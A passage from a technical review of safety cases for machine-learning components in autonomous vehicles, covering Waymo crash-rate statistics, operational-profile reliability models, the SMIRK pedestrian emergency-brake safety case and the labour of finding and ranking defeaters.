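The reductions are large, and Waymo has driven easily enough miles to rule out chance, but not yet enough to show that it meets Rushby's target. The published percentages imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death. Three such crashes in 271.3 million miles support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no more than 29 per billion miles. If none of them was fatal, the same mileage would support a limit of 11 fatal crashes per billion miles, about twice the target. Both calculations assume that the system never changed, although Waymo changed its software many times.

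*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method to examine crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024. The IIHS is an American research body funded by insurers. The reports to NHTSA include very minor contacts, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. After removing duplicates and ineligible incidents, they had 736 reports from all companies. They judged 22 per cent of these reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

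The autonomous cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles overall. That was 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on just two crashes.

None of the reported crashes was fatal, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would still have a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on comparable roads.

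The choice of human benchmark greatly affects the comparison between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues (IIHS) give human drivers 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71. The IIHS figure covers police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and concentrates on the busier districts where its cars drive. The two also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate by 76 per cent on the IIHS figures and 90 per cent on Waymo's. A safety case that quoted either percentage would have to justify the benchmark as carefully as the crash count.

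Insurance claims are another check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent less frequent than for drivers of the newest vehicles, which have better safety equipment.

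Some of the reduction in injuries occurred because fewer people were at risk, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. The results also do not extend to other companies. The IIHS researchers counted 41 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a rate because they had no comparable mileage.

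The crash data support the claim that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in certain cities. To extend this claim to later software or a new city, a safety case needs a substitution step, with a side claim that the new cars and conditions are equivalent to the old ones. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using its safety framework and safety case rather than the crash data, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

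### A failure rate that depends on the operational profile

A fleet's crash rate is an average over the conditions its cars happened to encounter. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a reliability model for learned classifiers that breaks the average into parts, so that developers can recalculate it when conditions change. The work, funded by Dstl, places the model in a CAE template that takes its argument about requirements from Adelard's defence templates.

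The model estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a randomly chosen input from real use. This depends on the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs. Dong and colleagues divide all possible inputs into small regions called cells. If Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of those that the classifier gets wrong, the overall failure probability is:

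λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

An invented example with three large regions shows what the weights do. The transport vehicle's classifier makes few mistakes by day and many at night. Between summer and winter, the network and its error rate in each region stay the same, and only the operational profile changes:

| Region | Share mislabelled | Summer profile | Winter profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
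| Dusk | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Night | 10% | 2% | 20% |

Summer: 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0037

Winter: 0.60 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0226

The failure probability rises from 0.37 per cent in summer to 2.26 per cent in winter. If the duty holder tolerates at most 1 per cent, the classifier is acceptable in summer but not in winter. Excluding night driving would reduce the winter figure to about 0.33 per cent, provided the vehicle reliably stops before nightfall.

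The example also shows why the rare region needs extra tests. If the developers test 1,000 images in the summer proportions, only 20 show night scenes. The classifier has a 12 per cent chance of labelling all 20 correctly, in which case the developers would see no sign of the problem that dominates in winter.

### From small neighbourhoods to an overall estimate

Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells than these. Their introductory example, based on a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, has points on a square instead of images. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could represent red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

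1. Measure how close together points of different classes come, and make the cells smaller than that distance. Every point in a cell should then have the same correct label. In the example, this produces 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the recorded points.
3. Sample new points within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains recorded points from both classes, assume that the classifier is always wrong there.
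4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency of use, add up the results, and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

This gives robustness evidence a role in a safety case, which the TIGARS team could not find. Each neighbourhood contributes to an overall failure probability in proportion to how often the system will meet inputs like those in it. Dong and colleagues also suggest that the result could provide the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

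In the example, the estimated failure probability is 0.49 per cent. Giving every cell equal weight lowers the estimate to 0.30 per cent, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

The ordinary test error was 1.8 per cent, almost four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error estimates the same quantity directly, and the two figures should agree. On a second artificial dataset, with sparser data, the test error was 8 per cent, nearly ten times the estimate of 0.83 per cent. One possible reason is how the method handles cells with no recorded points. It takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label there, so it counts the classifier as right even in cells where it is consistently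 wrong.

The upper bound also needs checking. The paper gives it as 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate, and lists a variance of 0.000004. But its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.9 per cent. Either the listed variances are standard errors or the bounds are too tight. A reviewer would have to settle which before the result could support a claim.

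Images are harder still because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Each image in one of the paper's case studies contains 196,608 numbers, so nobody could test every cell. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test a random sample of neighbourhoods around recorded images and weight the results by the estimated profile. If the recorded images already follow that profile, this seems to count common images twice, because they both appear more often in the sample and have larger weights.

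### The assumptions behind the estimate

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. Each is a possible defeater for a safety case that uses the model:

- Different classes are far enough apart to allow cells with a single correct label, and the existing data reveal that distance. A new image close to the boundary could show that the cells are too large.
- The data follow the operational profile. The paper admits that this often fails, because developers collect roughly equal numbers of each class for training. They can reweight the data or collect unlabelled images in service.
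- All inputs in a cell share one correct label. This follows from the first assumption, and fails with it.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. In a region that the training data missed, it may do worse.
- Inputs are evenly spread within each cell. Real changes, such as in lighting, may follow a pattern.
- The estimates for different cells are independent. The paper calls this hard to justify in practice and adopts it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.
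- When the method tests only a sample of neighbourhoods, the sampling causes most of the uncertainty. Errors in the estimated profile then do not appear in the upper bound.

Some of these doubts can shrink during operation, as new images show the real profile and the true distance between classes. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the assurance case accordingly. They also doubt that any equally rigorous model with weaker assumptions exists. Even if none does, the assumptions may not hold, and the indefeasibility criterion would require the developers to address each one for their own system.

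### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment. It uses YOLOv3 to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The researchers first worked out how a wrong label could lead to an accident. For example, a vehicle that fails to recognise a pipe may plan a path too close to it. They arranged such chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram engineers can use to divide the vehicle's tolerable accident rate among its components.

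Dong and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should be at least as safe as human divers or remote operators, but they found too little data on how often those people have accidents. They therefore had no justified threshold to compare with their estimate of the classifier's failure probability. The case study also simplifies perception. The researchers removed images with several labels and modelled only whether the label is right, leaving claims about an object's position, detection timing, and tracking for later work.

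The researchers also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. In both case studies they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the robot, it lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a drop that a test of robustness alone would not have shown. The researchers concluded that adversarial training could make the robot's system less reliable overall.

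### Assurance measured while the system operates

The reliability model produces a long-run average before deployment. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) instead calculates, from moment to moment, the probability that an unmanned aircraft moving along a runway is actually less than two metres from the centreline. A neural network estimates this distance from camera images, and a conventional controller corrects the steering.

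Asaadi and colleagues calculate this probability with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model of how related quantities change over time. It combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's earlier positions and the output of a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. The model can also forecast the probability a short time ahead, so the aircraft could slow down or stop before it drifts too far. They tested the model in a flight simulator, under clear and overcast skies and at different times of day.

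The result is easier to act on than an average, but it depends just as much on representative data. Asaadi and colleagues fitted their model to different samples from the same simulated environments they used for the neural network, so both could be wrong in conditions the simulator left out. They designed the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible positions when the inputs are unfamiliar. It divides the runway into nine bands, and seven of them lie within two metres of the centreline. An even spread would therefore give a probability of 7/9, or 78 per cent, that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline, even when the model has no useful information about its position. Anyone who used this measure to trigger a stop would have to set the threshold well above that figure.

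## A pedestrian emergency brake with a complete published safety case

SMIRK is a research system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. The Swedish research institute RISE built it with several engineering companies and made the code and data public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component and includes the supporting evidence. Readers can therefore check the claims against test results, which they cannot do with the defence templates.

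The case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, rather than Assurance 2.0. Borg and colleagues did not aim to meet the indefeasibility criterion or compare their case with it, so applying that criterion to SMIRK means judging their work by a standard they did not choose.

The case is also "complete" only in a limited sense, because it covers just the learned component. RISE assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262 and does not assure the outside software tools. The case does not cover deliberate attacks.

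### Six stages and six arguments

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each stage produces an argument, and together the arguments form the safety case for the component:

1. Scoping argues that the component meets the safety requirements that the system's hazard analysis has given it.
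2. Requirements assurance turns these into measurable requirements for the model and argues that they keep the original meaning.
3. Data management argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Model learning justifies the choice of model and training process, and reports the developers' own tests.
5. Verification argues that the model also meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development.
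6. Deployment argues that the component still meets its requirements once it is part of the whole system.

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which serves much the same purpose as CAE. The diagrams can include assumptions and justifications, but the AMLAS patterns do not include defeaters. The nearest equivalent in SMIRK's safety case is a log of known errors.

The method assumes that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the whole system has to support this assumption. SMIRK has no such case, so the assumption rests on a hazard workshop that the project partners held.

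### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. If it is less than four seconds, SMIRK takes the latest camera image.
2. A small version of YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and some handwritten rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
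4. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This could also be fatal, and the driver could not counteract it.

The system must therefore brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To satisfy the "if", the component has to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds. To satisfy the "only if", it has to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The numerical requirements follow from these:

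- Within 80 metres, detect the pedestrian in at least 93 per cent of images.
- Within 50 metres, miss the pedestrian in at most 7 per cent of images.
- Within 80 metres, make at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.
- Within 80 metres, place the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.
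- Process at least ten images per second.

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80-metre limit. The percentages are harder to justify. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false detections. They checked that SMIRK could achieve the 93 per cent, but they do not derive the percentages from a tolerable number of accidents. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the concretion lacks a well-supported side claim that a detector with exactly these error rates would be safe enough. The main evidence for that claim is a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations checked the requirements for problems.

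Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show how a better derivation could begin. For an invented stop-sign detector, they consider how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, how many it passes, and how many images it takes of each. They arrive at a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95 per cent of images within 80 metres, but do not give the intermediate figures. The example also allows false stop signs in just under 1 per cent of images, which at 20 images per second would be about one every five seconds. The rest of the car would have to filter them out. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise safety metrics as an open question.

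### A road with one pedestrian

Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD. The car drives on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 kilometres an hour. The pedestrian must also be upright, so the claim does not cover someone who has fallen in the road.

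All the images come from a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. RISE's *SMIRK Dataset* contains 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, the same 616 for each of eight simulated people. The developers varied the person's speed, direction and starting position, and kept the car with the camera stationary. Another 100 scenarios show geometric shapes crossing the road, for which SMIRK should not brake. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so labelling errors are much less of a concern.

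The developers kept each person and shape in only one of three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This separation answers the concern that test images might be near-copies of training images. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification tests. However, the 208,884 verification images provide plenty of evidence about different distances and angles but very little about different appearances, because they show only three people.

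### Required and achieved performance

The verification tests gave these results, which Borg and colleagues report as meeting every requirement once the monitor is switched on:

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
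| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including some with no pedestrian. SMIRK with its monitor missed the pedestrian in about 2 per cent of the images that had one within 80 metres.

The last row does not meet the requirement. Borg and colleagues compare the result with a limit of 3 per cent, but the requirement they state earlier in the paper allows only 1 per cent. Under the 1 per cent limit, the detector passes on its own but fails with its monitor. A reviewer could not accept the claim until the developers had explained which limit was right and why.

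SMIRK met the other two requirements easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and it never took longer than 52 milliseconds to process an image.

The developers then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated each with random changes of up to 10 per cent. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started braking at the first possible image, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres per second. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid the collision.

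SMIRK did not brake in any of the 26 runs with shapes. If those runs were a random sample of what the car would meet, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that ghost braking occurs in fewer than 11 per cent of such encounters.

### A monitor for unfamiliar objects

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has learned to do this with the training images, it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If xᵢ is one of the n values in the original image and x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value, the reconstruction error is:

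(1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects the object if the error is above 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that the number of validation images the monitor rejected would roughly equal the number of unfamiliar images in the validation set.

SMIRK's developers first gave the monitor the whole camera image. It could detect large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a sphere took up too little of the scene to affect the error much. They now cut out the detected object and stretch it to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The monitor still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least ten metres away.

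Without the monitor, the detector fails the requirement on false detections. About half of its 330 false detections within 80 metres were pyramids, and the rest were badly placed boxes around the child. The monitor rejected every shape and reduced the total to 23. But it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of missed pedestrian images within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, or about nine more for each false detection it removed.

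This could still be a reasonable trade-off. A driver whom SMIRK fails to help is no worse off than in a car without it, whereas ghost braking creates a new danger. The argument is weaker if drivers rely on the system and pay less attention. It also depends on the driver being able to brake in time, but an emergency brake is most useful when the driver has not reacted.

### The construction worker

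Nearly all of the additional misses involve one person. Each person appears in about 67,600 of the verification images, and SMIRK missed them this many times:

| Person | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues focus on the child, whom they call "the most troublesome slice of data". They show that, with the monitor, all but 294 of the misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply and the child takes up only a few pixels.

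The construction worker is a bigger problem. The monitor caused 2,546 additional misses of him, all within 50 metres according to the totals by distance. The child appears in about 29,000 images at that range. If the construction worker appears in about as many, as he should after the same 616 scenarios, SMIRK missed him in almost 9 per cent of them. Dividing by all images in the scenarios, as the project does for its overall rate, gives just over 8 per cent. Both figures exceed the 7 per cent limit. SMIRK is also required, separately, to identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance.

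The probable cause is that nobody in the training data wears work clothes. SMIRK's two main requirements conflict in his case, because it must identify every pedestrian but also reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The monitor can only test whether a detection resembles that data, so it can reject a real person in unfamiliar clothes. It might also reject wheelchair users, but the simulated population includes none.

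Another design choice makes a wrong rejection worse. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly whatever later images show, which removes the usual benefit of taking many images of each person. If the monitor rejects the first image of the construction worker, SMIRK will not brake for him, even if the next image is clear. A fast car would often start braking before it came within 50 metres, where the extra rejections occurred. But a car at 40 kilometres an hour travels only 44 metres in four seconds, so the first image could fall within that range.

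The whole-system tests did not reveal the problem. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios and their four variations, and SMIRK passed all eight tests. A system that failed to brake for him in one encounter in 11 would still pass eight independent tests nearly half the time.

### Three doubts under the indefeasibility criterion

Borg and colleagues avoid the doubt about real images by narrowing the claim. SMIRK's ODD exists only in the simulator, and RISE forbids using the system in a real vehicle. AMLAS requires a claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational one, which is easy to support when both are the same simulator. There would be no evidence for that claim if the system were used in a real car. Borg and colleagues say they have not systematically analysed how the case would transfer, but they expect the requirements to carry over and the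 data and deployment stages to change most. Their earlier research also found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators, so the same doubt would arise even with a change of simulator.

The simulated radar warrants the same caution, because all pedestrians share one standard radar signature and all shapes share another, much simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the whole-system tests.

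The published safety case only partly resolves the doubt about subgroups. For the child, an examination of the misses at each distance refuted the doubt within 80 metres. For pedestrians partly outside the image, the error log records it. SMIRK with its monitor missed 22 per cent of the 1,031 such images, which could matter when someone steps into the road from the side. The log does not mention the construction worker. His results are a rebutting defeater for the claim that SMIRK works regardless of appearance, and the published case does not answer this defeater.

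The developers could answer it by adding people in work clothes to the development data, retraining both networks and verifying them on new characters. They could also exclude construction workers from the ODD, but the claim would then be hard to use, because construction workers could still step in front of the car. Otherwise they would have to justify accepting the misses as a residual doubt. Until they did one of these, the top claim would be unsupported under Assurance 2.0.

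The developers defined the pedestrians in the ODD by looking through the simulator's catalogue, in which all children are boys and all road workers are men. This also narrows the claim and makes the data complete by definition. Even good results for every simulated person would give no reason to expect the same performance for anyone outside the catalogue, which leaves out most of the population.

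The doubt about the monitor's test data remains. The monitor rejected cubes and pyramids after development with cylinders, which is some evidence that it can recognise new shapes. But all five shapes are plain geometric solids that look very different from people. Borg and colleagues mention animals as objects that could cause ghost braking, but did not test any. A statue or a picture of a person would be a harder test, because the monitor might accept it as similar to the training data. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the negative examples vary very little, and call it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

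### What the narrow conditions bought and what they cost

The developers could complete the safety case only because the ODD was minimal. Nothing appears in the simulated world unless a script puts it there, so they could list every kind of person, object and movement and check that the data covered them. Developers of the military transport vehicle could never make such a list for a real site.

Even adding a second pedestrian would make this much harder. Pairing every existing scenario with every other would turn the 4,928 scenarios into about 12 million, before any change in weather, light or traffic. Researchers have since extended the dataset to scenes with several pedestrians, but a safety case for those scenes would also need new requirements and tests.

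However, the claim covers almost none of the situations in which people would want an emergency brake. It excludes towns, other traffic, groups of people, rain and darkness. Even on a quiet country road, it would stop applying as soon as another car appeared.

A real car would also have to recognise when it had left the ODD, as with low sun in the red-light example. SMIRK's monitor might have detected nightfall or fog when it examined the whole image, but it now examines only the detected object. No other component in the published design performs this check, so the driver would have to do it. Borg and colleagues suggest that future monitors will probably combine several views of the image.

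Despite these limits, producing the case took a two-year project and 34 documents, datasets and other evidence. Borg and colleagues conclude that even a very restricted ODD leads to a large safety case. They offer SMIRK as a starting point for research on extending an ODD and updating a case as the system changes.

Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as independent evidence about the benefits and limitations of AMLAS. They also describe a full application of the method to a wildfire-alert system, whose safety argument focuses on two failures, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. When AMLAS was applied to an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to revisit the hazard analysis,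 which AMLAS takes as given.

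## The work of finding, checking and maintaining defeaters in large cases

SMIRK's developers needed 34 pieces of evidence, including documents and datasets, for one detector on an almost empty road. A case for a whole vehicle would cover many more components, and Assurance 2.0 would also require the developers to find, investigate and record the doubts about each one.

Published counts give some idea of the scale. The defence templates by Bloomfield and colleagues run to 135 pages and include these lists of defeaters:

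| Template | Defeaters listed |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 18 |
| Hazard analysis | 10 |
| Sensor monitor | 13 |
| Learned sensor | 18 |

That makes 59 defeaters, and a further table covers changes after deployment. All of them are generic, so a real project would add doubts about its own roads, sensors and data. This is soon too much material to fit in a diagram. The worked example for requirements shows only three of the 18 defeaters, and the expanded diagram for the monitor omits some evidence for lack of space.

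Figures for labour are much scarcer. The tables give a suggested answer to each defeater but not the hours or reviewers it would take. The closest measure is SMIRK's two-year project, but it used AMLAS, which does not require a separate search for defeaters.

### Why the work grows faster than the system

Part of the growth comes from doubts that affect several branches of a case. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to consider each defeater in every branch and at every level it could affect. For example, if test cases are hard to derive from a requirement, the requirement may be badly defined, and the developers may also have misunderstood the risk it was meant to control.

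Ten of the 18 requirements defeaters affect more than one part of the case. Going by the table's own entries, the 18 defeaters lead to 34 checks for the vehicle as a whole and another 21 for each learned component. A vehicle with one learned component would need 55 checks, and a vehicle with five would need:

34 + 5 × 21 = 139

Someone also has to show that evidence is trustworthy before it can support a claim. For the test report in the red-light case, they might point to the records of which software version the testers used, but a reviewer can then ask who checked those records. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this "could get horribly recursive" and suggest moving the argument about trustworthiness into its own branch when the same procedures apply across the case.

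Suppose a case has 40 test reports, and each needs claims that it is consistent, traceable and reliable. Separate arguments would take 120 claims, while a shared branch might need only three. But with a shared branch, a fault in the shared system for tracking software versions would cast doubt on all 40 reports. Developers would still have to argue separately that each report is relevant, because relevance depends on the claim the report supports.

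Defeaters can have defeaters. In the requirements example, the justification for the list of doubts is that a panel of qualified people reviewed the requirements. A critic could question the panel's expertise, and then the expertise of whoever approved the panel. Bloomfield and colleagues caution against "unnecessary and disproportionate complexity" here, but they do not say where to stop. The indefeasibility criterion partly answers this, but developers still need to judge which doubts are credible.

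Independent review deliberately adds work. In his May 2026 talk, Stroud said that British nuclear operators justify complex technology by assessing how well the manufacturer developed it, then carrying out further checks independently of the manufacturer. They cannot count the same application of a technique towards both. A similar rule for vehicles would prevent a developer's tests from also counting as independent confirmation, but someone would have to pay for the extra tests.

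Dividing a case into more claims also makes a high confidence figure harder to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment with seven components, all of which must hold for its main claim to hold. If they are independent and equally certain, each needs a probability p such that:

p⁷ = 0.95

This gives p ≈ 0.993. With 100 components, each would need about 0.9995. A developer who splits a vague claim into ten precise ones may therefore get a lower overall figure, even though the argument is easier to examine. The paper treats this as a limitation of the calculation, and it would be a poor reason to write a less detailed case.

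The developers have to update the case again whenever the software changes. If the vehicle with five learned components received six updates a year, repeating all 139 requirements checks each time would mean 834 checks a year. For conventional software, engineers can often work out which parts of the case a change affects and recheck only those. Retraining a learned component makes that harder, as the new errors in the TIGARS experiment showed. During a phased release, the developers would also have to keep a valid case for each version on the road.

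### A checklist of seven kinds of doubt

Reviewers often look for defeaters without any fixed method, so the result depends on who is in the room. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to provide a common checklist. They searched 20 years of literature and found many partial assurance cases that did not mention defeaters at all. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments their own team had written for small drones. Two researchers independently labelled the defeaters and then agreed on seven categories:

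| Category | Example from a drone case |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights are taken as proof that the battery will last eight minutes |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The training data left out wind patterns around tall buildings |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
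| Structure | The ground station has no backup transmitter |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

Gohar and colleagues applied the categories to a new case for a system that decides whether a drone may fly, based on the mission, the weather and the operator's qualifications. Their published result is a set of examples like those in the table. They did not measure whether reviewers found more defeaters with the checklist than without it, and left user studies to future work. The new case shows that the categories can describe doubts about another drone system. This is a modest test because the categories are based partly on the same team's drone cases.

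The checklist is also rather coarse for learned components. Of its 38 subtypes, 18 are logical fallacies such as circular reasoning, and only two are mainly about learned components or changing data. The defence template for a learned sensor separates doubts about labels, diversity, overtraining and the amount of data, all of which could fall under "ML/AI" in the taxonomy. Developers of a self-driving car would probably do better to use the sensor template to examine the detector and the taxonomy to examine the reasoning around it.

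Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may limit reviewers' creativity, especially with new technology. Their uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", but this label does not help reviewers identify them.

### Language models as a source of defeaters

A language model can produce a long list of possible doubts in seconds. Gohar and colleagues cite two 2024 tests of this idea, one by their own group. They call the approach promising but say that it covers only some kinds of defeater, still needs human judgement, and is prone to hallucination (plausible but false statements). They give no success rates. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

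Precision, the share of a model's suggestions that are worth investigating, and recall, the share of the important defeaters that it finds, would help a safety team decide whether to use such a model. In an invented example, a model suggests 200 defeaters for the red-light case, and 40 are worth investigating. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to assess each suggestion, the review takes 50 hours, including 40 hours on suggestions that aren't worth investigating. The review may be worthwhile if the list includes a dangerous fault that everyone had missed, but less so if the engineers had already thought of all 40 useful defeaters.

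Recall is difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of defeaters. Suppose human reviewers listed 50 defeaters, and the model made 40 useful suggestions, of which 30 were on the human list and ten were new. The model's recall against that list is 60 per cent. But a test that used the list as the answer key would count the ten new defeaters as mistakes, although they are the model's most valuable suggestions.

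Gohar and colleagues suggest that giving the model the taxonomy as background might improve the results, but they have not tested this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes another use for language models, in which they replace a panel of experts and estimate how likely claims are to be true. This is meant to make the estimates reproducible, but a panel can reproduce the same mistake, and models trained on similar text may share blind spots, as similar detectors do.

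Stroud asks how much confidence a regulator should place in AI-generated assurance, and how to balance the benefits of automation against a loss of understanding. He thinks confidence requires understanding. If so, searching for defeaters is valuable partly because it teaches engineers about their own system. A team that accepted AI-generated defeaters and AI-generated answers to them could save most of the labour but be unable to explain why the car is safe.

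### Deciding what to investigate first

A team with dozens of unresolved defeaters has to start somewhere. The order does not change the standard, but it can affect how much work they waste. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes an order based on three considerations:

1. Investigate defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument before any others.
2. Next, take those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. A major redesign can make earlier, more detailed work irrelevant.
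3. Rank the rest by a score that favours defeaters that are likely to be correct, would raise confidence most if refuted, and need little effort to resolve.

The score is:

(wₚ × probability + wᵢ × impact) / (wₑ × effort)

Here, probability is the chance that the defeater is correct. Impact is the increase in confidence in the top claim if the team refutes it. Effort is a relative estimate between 0 and 1. The weights w reflect the team's priorities, so a team with few engineers might give more weight to effort.

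The paper applies this to a fragment of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. All the inputs are hypothetical, and all the weights are 1.

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks can go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
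| Managers may resist shutting the system down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate detection first. Impact has little effect on this result, because the scores would still be 1.25 and 0.81 if impact were zero in both rows. The paper notes the difference in scale and recommends testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

A more serious weakness for vehicles is that the score has no term for harm. Suppose one defeater is that the camera reads some green lights as red, and another is that it reads some red lights as green. With equal probability, impact and effort, they would get the same score, although the first error makes the car wait and the second could kill someone. The order in which the team investigates defeaters matters most when cars are already on the road, because people remain exposed to the possible danger until the team finds out whether the defeater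 is correct. A vehicle developer would therefore need to add severity to the criteria.

The method also assumes that defeaters are independent, but one set of night-time recordings might settle doubts about the detector, its monitor and the labels. The paper acknowledges such connections and leaves them to future work. For now, a team could group defeaters by the test that would resolve them and compare the groups. The team may also have to depart from the ranking when a test track or a specialist is available for only a few weeks, which the paper lists among its practical considerations.

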